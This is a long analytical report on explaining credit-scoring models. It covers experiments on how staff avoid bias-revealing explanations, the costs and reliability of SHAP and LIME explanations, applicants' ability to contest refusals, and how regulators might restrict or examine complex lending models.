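The explanation could reveal that the AI had counted a borrower's race or gender against them. Participants who knew this had to choose between following a recommendation that looked discriminatory and risking their bonus. Those who didn't look at the explanation could follow the AI without facing that choice. When participants learned that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk, they were 7.4 points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally.

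Another version of the experiment supports this interpretation. When the researchers replaced race and gender with an arbitrary detail, whether the borrower's phone number was odd or even, the difference between the two bonus groups almost disappeared. It also faded when participants expected an explanation in purely financial terms. People were therefore avoiding a particular kind of information, not extra reading in general.

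Avoiding the explanation may protect people's view of themselves, but it doesn't protect their reputation if others learn that they avoided it. Participants in a later stage could pay a small amount to reduce someone else's bonus. They took 13.3 percent of earnings from people with repayment bonuses who had accepted a biased recommendation. The penalties were 51 percent higher for people who had chosen not to find out about the bias.

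The participants were recruited from an online platform and could earn a dollar, so professional loan officers might behave differently. Loan officers could lose their jobs over discrimination, which gives them a reason to check for it. But officers whose pay depends on repayment have far more than a dollar to lose by overriding the model, and what they have read could become evidence in a lawsuit.

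If lenders' staff do behave this way, a rule that only makes explanations available to them will achieve less than its drafters expect. The AI Act's oversight duty has this weakness, because a lender that pays its overseers for repayments gives them a reason to avoid the explanations. The American duty to send reasons to rejected applicants is less vulnerable, because applicants get the reasons whether or not anyone at the lender has thought about them.

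People also undervalue explanations when fairness is not an issue. In a second experiment, the AI rated a borrower as high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent the gap studying full-time for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more useful, because if the gap had caused the high rating, they could now correct the mistake. Yet the amount they would pay for the explanation fell by 25.6 percent.

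When the researchers walked participants through the reasoning, the amount rose by 23.7 percent instead. A lender could cheaply teach its staff the same reasoning and would profit from their better decisions. It has less reason to encourage staff to read explanations that reveal discrimination, because those explanations led participants to override the most profitable recommendation.

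## Why do firms keep opaque models and add explanations afterward?

For many firms, keeping an opaque model and explaining its decisions afterward is the cheapest way to comply. Most credit and AI laws require reasons for a decision but let the firm choose its model, so a lender can keep an opaque one and use separate software to produce the reasons. The lender's predictions stay just as accurate, but the reasons may be poor, and the people who depend on them are mostly applicants it has refused.

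### The cheaper of two costs

A lender with a black-box model can satisfy an explanation rule in two ways. It can switch to an interpretable model and accept the performance penalty, or it can pay for post-hoc explanations, which take software, staff and extra review. If the lender cares only about profit:

cost of the rule = the smaller of the performance penalty and the cost of explaining the black box

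Suppose a consumer lender would earn €1.5 million a year less with an additive model than with a black box, roughly the gap that the trade credit simulation implied for a €1 billion portfolio. If explaining the black box costs €500,000 a year, the lender still earns €1 million more by keeping it. The lender would not have this reason to keep the black box if an additive model predicted equally well.

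Lenders may also overestimate how much accuracy they would lose with an interpretable model. *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring* (Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit, 2025) tested several kinds of model on four public credit datasets. XGBoost had an average AUC of 0.837 and logistic regression 0.783, though four datasets are too few to rule out chance. A lender that compares XGBoost only with its old logistic scorecard sees a gap of that size and may never try an explainable boosting machine, which nearly matched or beat XGBoost in the tests described earlier.

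### What financial firms use

The most detailed public figures come from the UK. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Three-quarters used AI. Gradient boosting was the most common type of model, accounting for 32 percent of all uses.

Of the firms that used AI, 81 percent used some explainability method. Feature importance, which ranks a model's inputs by their overall influence, was the most common at 72 percent, followed by SHAP at 64 percent. More than half of the firms used at least three methods.

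The survey covers every use of AI, including fraud detection and IT, and retail banking accounts for only 11 percent of uses. It also counts the use of SHAP to find bugs, so it doesn't show that 64 percent of lenders use SHAP to explain refusals. The regulators have since run a fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), so the current shares may differ.

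Other evidence suggests that SHAP is popular. Ballegeer and colleagues cite a 2023 European Banking Authority report in which it was the most common interpretability tool. Alonso and Carbó (2022), in *Accuracy of Explanations of Machine Learning Models for Credit Decisions*, cite FinRegLab's research as evidence that the industry uses SHAP.

Some firms have little choice because they buy their models from outside suppliers. A lender can't redesign a model it bought, but it can often run an explanation tool on the outputs. According to the Bank of England, outside suppliers provided a third of AI uses in 2024, and 46 percent of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because of such products.

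Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, cites research in which other banks tended to prefer simple models that were accurate enough, and reports the same from personal experience. These banks valued interpretability mainly because it helped their own staff improve the models. An interpretable model doesn't guarantee that applicants will get good reasons, because the lender still has to write them.

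Firms can also take a middle course and constrain the black box before explaining it. De Haro Rodríguez and Alonso report that monotonicity constraints made XGBoost easier to interpret on the Lending Club data. They also ran a statistical test, called a Shapley regression, on SHAP's output. The inputs with the largest SHAP values were also the most statistically significant, with or without the constraints.

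The constraints can also make reasons more useful to applicants. When a refusal letter lists low income, an unconstrained model might still treat a higher income as riskier. If the constraints rule that out, the applicant knows that a raise won't count against her.

### One refusal, five lists of reasons

SHAP borrows a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's predicted risk and that of some comparison case. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give the formula for input j when the model has d inputs:

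φⱼ = Σ [ |J|! × (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J and j) − v(J) ]

The sum runs over every group J of the other inputs, and |J| is the number of inputs in J. The term v(J) is the model's average prediction when the inputs in J have the applicant's values and the rest come from the comparison cases. In effect, SHAP switches the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much switching input j changes the prediction.

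Take an invented model with two inputs:

| | Low card use | High card use |
|---|---|---|
| No late payments | 5% risk | 10% risk |
| Late payments | 10% risk | 35% risk |

The lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 12 percent, so it refuses an applicant with both late payments and high card use. Suppose it compares her with someone who has neither. If SHAP switches late payments first, the risk rises from 5 to 10 percent, and card use then adds 25 points. In the other order, card use adds 5 points and late payments add 25, so each factor averages 15 points.

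Now suppose the lender compares her with an applicant who has late payments but low card use, and whose risk is 10 percent. The two differ only in card use, so card use gets all 25 points and late payments get none.

Lenders often compare an applicant with many people. Suppose 60 percent of the comparison group have neither late payments nor high card use, 30 percent have only late payments, and 10 percent have only high card use. SHAP then assigns 16.5 points to high card use and 11.5 to late payments. High card use ranks first only because it is rarer in the comparison group.

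LIME, the other well-known method, makes altered copies of the applicant's file, scores them with the black box, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results. It gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. With two yes-or-no inputs there are only four possible files, and the explanation depends on how much weight LIME gives to the file that differs from the applicant's on both inputs.

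| Method | Late payments | High card use |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, compared with someone who has neither problem | 15 | 15 |
| SHAP, compared with someone who has only late payments | 0 | 25 |
| SHAP, compared with the mixed group | 11.5 | 16.5 |
| LIME, all four files count equally | 15 | 15 |
| LIME, the file with neither problem is ignored | 25 | 25 |

All five rows describe the same model and applicant, and none contains an arithmetic error. Regulation B lets a lender choose among several comparisons, so a US lender could defend more than one of these lists.

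None of the lists shows that fixing either problem alone would lower her risk to 10 percent and get her the loan, which is what would help her most to know. An applicant who sees two equal reasons may assume she has to fix both. A counterfactual explanation, which gives a change that would have reversed the decision, would be more useful here. The lender could tell her that paying down her cards would have been enough. She may be able to do that this month, whereas late payments stay on her file for years. But the lender has to choose that counterfactual over the one about late payments.

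Running SHAP and LIME on a readable model with the same four risks would produce the same five lists. The lender could instead print that model's small table of risks, which it can't do for a model with 500 trees.

### Do the tools find the right inputs?

Explanations of a real credit model are hard to check because nobody knows the correct answer. Alonso and Carbó therefore created artificial loan data in which they set how much each input affected default. They trained XGBoost and a deep neural network on the data, then compared each input's true importance with the estimates from two tools, SHAP and permutation importance. Permutation importance shuffles one input's values among borrowers and measures how much worse the model predicts.

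SHAP was more accurate, particularly with XGBoost, but both tools' accuracy varied considerably with the dataset and the model. A lender therefore can't assume that a tool that worked on one portfolio will work on another.

The test was also easier than real lending in that its artificial inputs had little correlation with each other, and both tools treat inputs as independent. With real data, SHAP may run the model on a borrower who earns €1,500 a month and pays €2,500 in rent. The training data contain hardly any such people, so the prediction means little, but it still affects the explanation. Alonso and Carbó note that lenders can reduce the problem by treating a group of correlated inputs as one. They tested only how much each input matters across all borrowers, and a tool could get that right but still misstate the reasons for individual refusals.

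Ballegeer and colleagues measured whether individual explanations were stable, not whether they were correct. They drew 25 training sets from each of four datasets at each of eight default rates, from 1 to 30 percent. They trained a model on each set and explained its predictions for the same 300 people.

The main measure is the standard deviation of an input's importance divided by its average. For example, if card use gets 10, 12 and 14 points in three runs, the result is 2/12, or 0.17. If it gets 4, 12 and 20 points, the result is 8/12, or 0.67. For both SHAP and LIME, this ratio tended to rise as defaults became rarer, especially at default rates of 1 and 3 percent. When a model has few defaulters to learn from, a handful of cases can change which inputs seem to matter. An applicant who reapplies after the lender retrains its model could therefore get different reasons even if their file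 hasn't changed.

Not all of this instability comes from the explanation tools. Each run trained a new model, and if that model relied on different inputs, the explanation should have changed. The results also average over four types of model, including logistic regression, so they don't show that black boxes have less stable explanations than interpretable models.

Ballegeer and colleagues found a clearer trade-off in cost-sensitive models, which take the size of each loan into account and learn to avoid expensive defaults instead of treating every default alike. On a measure that weights predicted risks by the money at stake, standard XGBoost did 29 percent better than a lender with no model, and cost-sensitive XGBoost did 55 percent better. But the explanations of cost-sensitive models were less stable at nearly every default rate, so a lender could increase its profit while giving applicants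 less consistent reasons. When the researchers counted the cost of actual approvals and refusals, however, the two versions of XGBoost performed about equally well.

Günther and colleagues cite research showing that different explanation methods tend to explain the same prediction quite differently, and that the results are sensitive to a tool's settings. More than half of the AI-using firms in the 2024 UK survey had at least three explanation methods, so many of them could choose the explanation that looked best.

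A dishonest firm could go further and manipulate the explanations themselves. Ballegeer and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers hid a model's discrimination against women from both SHAP and LIME. Other researchers have shown that a firm can develop a model and its explanations together so that the explanations always look harmless, and that outsiders find it hard to detect manipulation afterward. These experiments show that manipulation is possible, not that lenders do it. But a firm that gains from hiding how its model works can do so and still send every applicant a list of reasons.

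### Can an applicant use the reasons to object?

An applicant may want reasons so that she can improve her finances and apply again, which researchers call recourse. Or she may think the lender was wrong and want it to reverse the decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that the usual methods give little help in challenging a decision.

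Suppose LIME reveals that a model rates a larger loan as safer, putting an applicant's risk at 14 percent for €10,000 and 13 percent for €12,000. She objects, reasonably, that a larger loan is harder to repay. At least one of the figures must be wrong, but it may be the second, which perhaps should be 15 percent. The estimate for the €10,000 loan she requested may be correct, so the lender can concede the error and still refuse her.

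Freiesleben and colleagues reach the same conclusion about counterfactuals and about anchors, which are rules such as "applicants with both problems are nearly always refused". Combined with common sense, these can expose a mistake in a similar case, but they don't show that the applicant's own decision was wrong. The paper identifies three kinds of evidence that would:

- Equally good models disagree. If a lender trains ten models that perform equally well and four would approve her, the refusal depends on which one it happened to choose.
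- The file is wrong. Perhaps a missed payment belongs to somebody else, and the model would approve her without it.
- The model left out something decisive, such as a signed contract for a much better-paid job.

None of these requires the lender to explain how its model works. The argument applies equally to interpretable models, because a missed payment recorded in error makes a scorecard as mistaken as a black box. Freiesleben and colleagues believe that EU data protection law already entitles people to some of this evidence. Providing it would cost lenders more than running SHAP, because they would have to train extra models and pay staff to consider new facts.

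Weaker evidence may be enough to get a decision reviewed. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) requires only evidence of a serious possibility of error, and the odd result about loan size might qualify. The EU's new consumer credit rules let borrowers ask for human review, so a poor explanation could still help if the reviewer takes it seriously.

Günther and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about how much any single explanation can reveal. They call an explanation of an applicant's score informative if it narrows down how the model could treat other people more than the score alone does. They prove that SHAP fails this test for decision trees of unlimited depth, although it passes for trees with only a few levels.

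The results are similar for other methods and other kinds of model, and giving people a limited number of extra explanations doesn't help. The paper concludes informally that useful explanations for everyone are possible only if the model is "already simple". This gives Rudin's position some mathematical support, because post-hoc methods work best on models that are simple enough to need little added explanation.

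The theorem is less of a problem for recourse. An applicant who learns that the lender would have approved her with lower card balances knows what to change, even though she may not know how the lender treats other applicants. It is also unclear how the proof applies to boosting. Lenders keep each tree shallow, but adding up 500 shallow trees can produce a function as complicated as one very deep tree.

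Górski warns that technical explanations can become a "regulatory fiction", in which lenders comply with the law on paper but consumers learn nothing they can use. For example, a lender might truthfully report that income has a weight of 50 percent in its model overall, even though a particular applicant's problem was credit history. In the user research Górski cites, people without technical training often didn't know how to interpret SHAP or LIME output.

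The paper proposes that lenders justify their decisions instead, as judges do. A judge argues from the facts and the rules to a conclusion, without describing what went on in their brain. Applicants would find a letter written this way easier to understand and dispute.

But a justification can be persuasive without being the real reason. If a black box refuses someone a loan because of a false pattern in its data, a skilled employee could write a sensible letter attributing the refusal to the person's debts. In the US, such a letter would break the rule that lenders must give their actual reasons. The proposal therefore works only if someone at the lender reconsiders each refusal and reverses it when there is no good justification, which is expensive for a lender with many refusals.

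### The case for explaining a black box

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) defends post-hoc explanations with a test. If an explanation describes how a model uses its inputs, it should be possible to rebuild the model's predictions from the explanation. Selbæk and Hammer collected explanations for many cases and averaged them into one curve per input, showing, for example, how many points SHAP typically gives each level of blood pressure. To predict a new case, they read its value off each curve and added the values, with no further training.

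They tested this on 13 real datasets. The table shows average AUCs for those with a yes-or-no outcome:

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box (average of four types) | 0.917 |
| Additive model | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

Choosing the additive model over the black box lowers AUC by 0.017. The predictor rebuilt from SHAP comes within 0.005 of the additive model, so someone studying the SHAP curves would see nearly everything an additive model would show. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that a black box with explanations performs well, because a firm keeps the extra accuracy and loses little insight. LIME did much worse, partly because its default settings shrink the effects it reports.

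This is good evidence that SHAP curves give engineers and auditors a fair picture of a model as a whole. It is weaker evidence that the explanations in refusal letters are accurate, because each curve averages many explanations, which smooths out individual errors, while an applicant gets only one.

The results also look less favorable when the target is the model's own score rather than the real outcome. Curves built from SHAP reproduced about 80 percent of the variation in the black boxes' predictions, and those built from LIME reproduced 54 percent. A refusal depends on the lender's score, so an applicant needs an explanation of that score, including any part that doesn't improve the prediction.

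The curves miss mainly the effect of inputs acting together. In the invented credit model, late payments and high card use add 5 points each on their own but 30 together, so 20 of the 30 points come from the combination. A black box outperforms an additive model by capturing interactions like this. The lender profits from them, while the applicant gets a list that divides their effect among separate inputs without showing the combination.

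The 0.017 gap may not carry over to credit, because none of the 13 datasets is about lending. Selbæk and Hammer left out the German Credit data because most of its columns are yes-or-no, which makes the methods hard to tell apart. Adding pair terms to their additive model might have narrowed the gap, while comparing it with the best single black box might have widened it. They also accept that their results don't show whether people can audit, contest or act on a decision.

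Another of their experiments shows how hard it would be for a supervisor to enforce a quality standard. They damaged explanations and tested whether six quality measures gave the damaged versions lower scores. Three, including their own, scored the intact version higher at least 95 percent of the time. Two others, which favor explanations that concentrate on a few inputs, scored the damaged version higher about two-thirds of the time. A lender that had to prove the quality of its explanations could pass with a bad tool if it were free to choose the measure.

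### Who pays for poor reasons

The consumer lender from the start of this section saves €1 million a year by explaining its opaque model instead of replacing it. Suppose it refuses 20,000 people a year, and one in ten refusal letters is misleading. If each of those 2,000 people loses €300, perhaps by paying off the wrong debt first or taking a more expensive loan elsewhere, they lose €600,000 a year in total. The lender saves more than these applicants lose, but they get no share of the saving because they were refused loans.

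If one letter in five is misleading, applicants lose €1.2 million, which is more than the lender saves. The lender would still keep the black box, because applicants' losses don't appear in its accounts. For the same reason, it has little incentive to improve the letters. Suppose a better method costs €200,000 a year and reduces the misleading share from one in ten to one in twenty. Applicants would gain €300,000, but the lender would lose money unless the improvement saved it at least €200,000 in fines or complaints.

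These figures are invented, and nobody appears to have measured how often real refusal letters mislead people or how much those people lose as a result. It is clearer who bears the loss. A lender that gives up accuracy loses profit and can pass some of that loss on to the customers it approves, but if it keeps its accuracy and sends poor reasons, the loss falls on the applicants it rejects. They can't negotiate the price of a loan they didn't get, and few can tell that the reasons they were given are wrong.

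Some applicants gain when a lender keeps an opaque model and adds explanations afterward. A more accurate model refuses fewer people who would have repaid, and getting the loan is worth more to those people than a good explanation of a refusal. The applicants who lose are those who are still refused and whose letters mislead them.

Errors in the file make this worse. Suppose the late payments on the invented applicant's record belong to someone else. Without them, her risk would be 10 percent and the lender would approve her. But if the lender compares her with people who already have late payments, her letter lists only high card use. She has no reason to check her payment history, so she may spend months paying down her cards when a phone call to correct the error could have got her the loan.

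## Is it better to restrict models or to examine complex ones?

A regulator that distrusts lenders' complex models can ban them, or allow them and examine the parts most likely to cause harm. Examining them is probably better when the regulator knows which harm to look for and has the data and staff to do so. But the main evidence for this is one theoretical model and one dataset, and the simple models tested on that dataset were weaker than those a lender could build. Examining a model also doesn't tell applicants why they were refused, so it can't replace a duty to explain.

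### A regulator who sees only a summary

*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) describes a lender that builds a credit model and a regulator with different goals for that model. The lender wants to minimize squared error, which for predicted probabilities is the Brier score. The regulator may also want similar predictions for different ethnic groups, or a model that still works in a recession.

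The regulator can't follow a model with hundreds of trees. It sees only a summary, a linear regression of the model's predictions on a few variables. Suppose the summary shows that predicted risk rises by 3 points when card balances go from half the limit to the full limit. The regulator can order the lender to reduce that to 2 points. The lender must then change its predictions until the summary shows 2, but it still controls everything the summary leaves out.

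Alternatively, the regulator can allow only models as simple as the summary. It can then read and set every weight, but the predictions lose any accuracy the other variables would have added.

### An example with two variables

Blattner and colleagues illustrate the choice with an example that uses two yes-or-no facts about a borrower, whether they have defaulted before and whether they have a home equity line of credit, which lets people borrow against their house. Having the credit line is a good sign in normal times but a bad one in a downturn. The lender cares about the average across both, while the regulator cares about the downturn.

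Suppose half of all applicants have defaulted before, and 30 percent have a credit line, whether or not they have defaulted. With invented numbers, the predicted default risks are:

| Applicant | Lender's ideal | Regulator's ideal | Simple model, past default only | Complex model, check on past default | Complex model, check on credit line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No default, no credit line | 8% | 10% | 10.6% | 11.8% | 10% |
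| No default, credit line | 4% | 12% | 10.6% | 7.8% | 12% |
| Default, no credit line | 25% | 27% | 28.8% | 28.8% | 27% |
| Default, credit line | 25% | 33% | 28.8% | 28.8% | 33% |
| Average squared distance from regulator's ideal | 22 | 0 | 4.2 | 7.6 | 0 |

A check on past default lets the regulator set the average risk for people who have defaulted and for people who have not. But the lender still treats a credit line as a good sign for people who have never defaulted, which is what the regulator wanted to prevent. The simple model is closer to the regulator's ideal because it ignores credit lines. A check on credit lines does better than either, because it corrects the only thing the lender and the regulator disagree about and leaves the lender free to use past defaults as it likes.

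A general summary reports the variables that explain most of a model's predictions, which here would be past default. Blattner and colleagues point out that many standard explanation tools work this way, and they recommend a targeted summary of the variables that best explain the disagreement.

The simple model's advantage over the badly aimed check depends on how much the two facts interact. In the example, a credit line changes risk by 4 points more for people with a past default than for people without one. If that difference were more than about 9 points and the average effects stayed the same, even the badly aimed check would beat the simple model.

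### The condition for allowing complexity

Let f(x) be the lender's ideal prediction for an applicant with file x, and fᴾ(x) the regulator's. The few variables in the summary are z, and β is a set of weights on them. According to the paper's Theorem 1, the regulator should allow complex models if:

min over β of E[(f(x) − fᴾ(x) − z′β)²] < min over β of E[(fᴾ(x) − z′β)²]

E is the average over applicants, and the two sides may use different variables. The left side measures how much of the disagreement the summary misses, and the right side measures how much of the regulator's ideal a simple model misses. Examining complex models is therefore better than restricting them when the disagreement is easier to summarize than the regulator's ideal model.

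In the example, a check on credit lines makes the left side 0. The right side is 4.2 for a simple model based on past default, so the regulator should allow complex models. With a check on past default, the left side is 7.6, so the regulator should restrict models.

The proof relies on splitting squared error into two parts, one that depends only on the weights the regulator has fixed and one that depends only on the rest of the model. The lender's best choice for the rest is therefore the same whatever the regulator demands, so the regulator can correct what it sees without making the hidden part worse.

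Restricting models is better if the disagreement is very large, if it is too complicated for a few variables to capture, or if a simple model is nearly as good as a complex one. The last condition matters most here, because additive models lose little accuracy on most public credit data.

The theorem's second part covers cases where the two sides agree about each person's risk but care about different people. A software company and a hospital, for example, may serve different patients. A complex model then needs no check, because the best prediction for each patient is the same for both. A simple model has to compromise between patients, and the compromise that suits the company's patients may not suit the hospital's. The result assumes plenty of data on every kind of patient, which a hospital with unusual patients may not have.

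A dislike of gaps between groups also fits the theorem. If f is the predicted chance of repayment, a regulator that wants a smaller gap in average predictions has this ideal:

fᴾ(x) = f(x) − λ × (g(x) − ḡ) / (2ḡ(1 − ḡ))

Here g(x) is the share of people with file x who belong to the majority group, ḡ is that group's share of all applicants, and λ is how strongly the regulator dislikes the gap. With ḡ at 0.8 and λ at 0.032, the formula lowers predicted repayment by 1.5 points for a file with g(x) of 0.95 and raises it by 4 points for a file with g(x) of 0.4. The best variables to check are then those that predict group membership, rather than those that predict default. US law might not allow this correction, for the reasons given earlier for separate cutoffs.

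### The test on credit card files

Blattner and colleagues tested the theory on about 300,000 American credit bureau files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. The files held 518 variables, and the outcome was whether the person defaulted on the card within 24 months. The researchers inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses, and classified about 20 percent of the sample as belonging to a minority.

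The complex model was XGBoost with all 518 variables. The simple model was a linear regression on five variables, and each check also used five. The approval gap is how much more often the lender would approve majority applicants if it required a predicted repayment chance of at least 85 percent.

| Model | Squared error | Approval gap |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no check | 0.0934 | 4.5 points |
| Complex, general check | 0.1025 | 0.9 points |
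| Complex, targeted check | 0.1031 | almost none |
| Simple, lender chooses the weights | 0.1103 | 1.8 points |
| Simple, regulator chooses the weights | 0.1142 | 1.0 point |

Predicting the average repayment rate for everyone would give an error of about 0.130. The complex model under the targeted check beat both simple models on accuracy and the gap, so in this comparison the lender and the regulator should both prefer it.

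The general check mostly covered missed payments and debt collection. The targeted check added average credit limits and whether people had recently paid their cards in full. In the lender's own model, a higher average limit went with a lower predicted risk of default. The check slightly reversed that effect.

The targeted check raised the lender's error by 0.0097, while restricting the lender to its own simple model would have raised it by 0.0169. Blattner and colleagues call the loss of predictive power from the check small, but it was more than half the loss expected from the restriction.

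In a second test, on recessions, the researchers added 50,000 people whom card companies had recently rejected. They assumed all of them would default in a downturn and none would in good times. The regulator cared only about the downturn, and the lender gave it a weight of 20 percent. The last column applies the lender's weights to the paper's figures.

| Model | Error in good times | Error in a downturn | Lender's weighted error |
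|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no check | 0.0932 | 0.1778 | 0.110 |
| Complex, targeted check | 0.1246 | 0.1555 | 0.131 |
| Simple, lender chooses the weights | 0.1044 | 0.1959 | 0.123 |
| Simple, regulator chooses the weights | 0.1333 | 0.1752 | 0.142 |

The regulator again does better with the targeted check than with either simple model. The lender does better with the check only if the regulator would otherwise set the simple model's weights. If the lender could choose them, it would prefer the simple model. The paper's conclusion that both sides gain from complexity is therefore weaker for recessions than for the approval gap.

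### Was the simple model a fair opponent?

The five-variable regression is a weak baseline. In the same data, a linear model with all 518 variables had an error of 0.0959, close to XGBoost's 0.0934. Most of the simple model's loss of accuracy therefore came from dropping 513 variables, and only about 15 percent came from replacing trees with a linear formula. A commercial credit score used alone had an error of 0.1031, lower than the five-variable regression's and equal to the complex model's under the targeted check.

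A formula with 518 terms is hard for anyone to read, so the linear model is not a practical alternative either. But lenders can choose something in between, such as an additive model with 20 or 30 well-chosen curves, which Blattner and colleagues didn't test. They repeated the comparison with ten and twenty variables and found the same pattern, but the simple models were still linear.

A regulator could also check a readable model. The correction only changes the weights on the five checked variables, so it should raise the full linear model's error by about as much as it raises XGBoost's. The linear model's error would then be roughly 0.106, still better than 0.110. The data show that a targeted check beats a very short regression, but they don't show that a black box beats a good additive model when both are checked the same way.

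### What the regulator has to know

The theory assumes that the regulator knows which harm it fears and how applicants' files relate to repayment. In the test, the regulator also trained its own boosted trees to work out what weights to demand. A real regulator would need similar data and skills, and could still miss a problem it hadn't thought of, like the asthma error in the pneumonia data.

In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2026) offer a partial answer. They propose that regulators start by examining patterns of error across groups and types of decision. If a lender wrongly refused 10 percent of creditworthy people in one group and 25 percent in another, it would have to justify the difference or disclose more about its model. The regulator doesn't need a theory of what went wrong, and the error rates don't reveal the lender's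 formula to competitors or to applicants who might game it.

In credit, however, a lender has no repayment records for the people it refused, so it can count its bad loans but not its mistaken refusals, which matter more to applicants. It could estimate how many refusals are mistaken by approving a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse, but it would have to bear the cost of any extra defaults.

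In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (2020), Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about restrictions from a different starting point. In their model, the best regulation makes firms disclose their algorithms but doesn't restrict how firms train them. Blattner and colleagues ask what a regulator should do when it can't obtain or process that much information.

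Firms may respond to examinations by making their models harder to examine, as Lambin and Raizonville showed. Examiners may also disagree. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested evidence from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to trace the calculations inside a neural network. The conclusions changed with analytic choices that were all defensible, so two competent auditors could report different things about the same system. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) says that using such methods to show that a model contains no dangerous mechanism remains a largely unsolved problem, especially when the auditor has limited access.

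A regression on five named variables avoids much of this, since two examiners with the same data and predictions will get the same weights. It also avoids a problem that *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) describes mathematically. For any model and any permitted error, an explanation must have some minimum complexity, so no one can obey a rule that demands a simpler explanation with no more error. The targeted check doesn't require this, because its summary doesn't have to describe the whole model accurately.

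A regulator's examination of a complex model doesn't help a refused applicant, who never sees the regulator's summary. The lender still owes the applicant reasons under US and EU law, and if it keeps a black box, it will probably produce them with a tool such as SHAP. The cost of examination is therefore added to the cost of explanations.

### What supervision costs

Alonso-Robisco and Carbó (2022), in *Machine learning in credit risk*, used the process by which supervisors approve banks' capital models to identify up to 13 factors that might add to the cost of supervising a model. The factors fall into three groups: statistics, such as unstable predictions; technology, such as dependence on outside suppliers; and market conduct, such as bias and poor interpretability.

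Each model gets a score from 1 to 5 in each group. The researchers weight the groups by how often official documents mention them, so the weights for credit scoring differ from those for capital. Dividing by the highest possible total gives a burden between 0.20 and 1. These are the results for credit scoring on a public loan dataset:

| Model | AUC gain over plain logistic regression | Supervisory burden |
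|---|---|---|
| Lasso regression | 0.2% | 0.20 |
| Decision tree | 0.4% | 0.38 |
| XGBoost | about 5% | 0.40 |
| Random forest | about 4% | 0.53 |
| Neural network | 1.7% | 0.86 |

The decision tree is readable but about as hard to supervise as XGBoost, because its predictions changed a lot when the researchers retrained it on different samples. A ban on black boxes would therefore not necessarily make supervision easy. The neural network was the hardest to supervise and gained less accuracy than XGBoost, so a supervisor could reasonably ask a lender why it needed one.

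The burden is a score based on judgment, not an amount of money. The measure of interpretability is also doubtful. For the black boxes, it is the number of seconds SHAP takes to run, but SHAP can finish quickly and still produce an explanation nobody understands.

### Writing a rule that examiners can enforce

Examiners also need a rule that defines compliance. Nahar, Rowlett and colleagues tried to write one in the summer of 2023 and describe the attempt in *Regulating Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (2024). Over ten weeks, a sociology student drafted rules on explaining AI decisions, and a computer science student tried to comply with them, using models that predicted illnesses and loan defaults. The second student also looked for loopholes by writing deliberately bad explanations that met the rules. Faculty members and doctoral students advised both.

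The early drafts were too vague to enforce. One required developers to report the "confidence" of each output, but the engineers couldn't tell whether this meant the predicted probability, the model's accuracy or the reliability of the explanation tool. A later version referred to industry best practices, but the engineers knew of no agreed standard. Precise wording could also cause problems. One draft limited explanations to three lines of 12-point type, which left too little room to explain anything and ruled out charts, so the team dropped it.

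The later drafts worked better because they stated who needed the explanation and what for. A loan officer deciding whether to trust a score needs different information from an applicant who wants to contest a refusal. As with a targeted check, the regulator has to name the problem before it can choose what to ask for.

The team also concluded that technical evidence such as a SHAP chart doesn't show that anyone understands it. To show that, a company has to test its explanations on the people who will use them. Even the draft from the final week didn't require such testing. Requiring a user study would burden small lenders most, because it is another largely fixed cost.

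Nahar and colleagues are optimistic because two students, with guidance, produced usable drafts in seven weekly rounds. But they didn't settle on a single rule to recommend, and no company with money at stake tried to evade their drafts. The participants could recognize a bad explanation even when they disagreed about what a good one would contain, which is encouraging for examiners.

### Who pays under each design

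Regulators can also wait for harm and penalize it afterward. The three designs put the cost on different people:

| Design | Who pays first | Who may pay in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | The lender, through worse predictions | Borrowers, if the rule covers every lender |
| Targeted examination | The supervisor, for staff and data, and the lender, for corrections | Taxpayers, or banks' customers if the supervisor charges banks fees |
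| Penalties for bad outcomes | The people harmed before the penalty | Shareholders, and applicants whom a cautious lender refuses |

The cost of restriction grows with the amount lent, while much of the cost of examination is fixed. Suppose restriction costs a lender €1.5 million a year for every €1 billion of loans, as it did for the consumer lender in the previous section. Examining a lender of any size costs the supervisor €400,000 in time and the lender €200,000, and the corrections cost the lender another €500,000 per €1 billion of loans. Examination is then cheaper overall for lenders with more than €600 million of loans.

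But if taxpayers fund the supervisor, lenders don't pay for its time and would prefer examination from €200 million upward. Between €200 million and €600 million, they would therefore favor examination even though it costs society more than restriction. Charging lenders the full cost of their examinations would remove that incentive, but it would also give small lenders a stronger reason to use scorecards.

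A regulator can penalize bad outcomes without examining the model, but Blattner and colleagues see two problems with relying on penalties alone. Outcomes take time to appear, up to two years in their credit card data. A regulator also can't easily tell a bad model from bad luck. If a lender expects 100 defaults and gets 150, its model may be bad, or the local factory may have closed. A lender that fears punishment for bad luck will refuse borderline applicants, so the penalty harms them too. Blattner and colleagues suggest checking models before lenders use them and also fining lenders for bad outcomes afterward.

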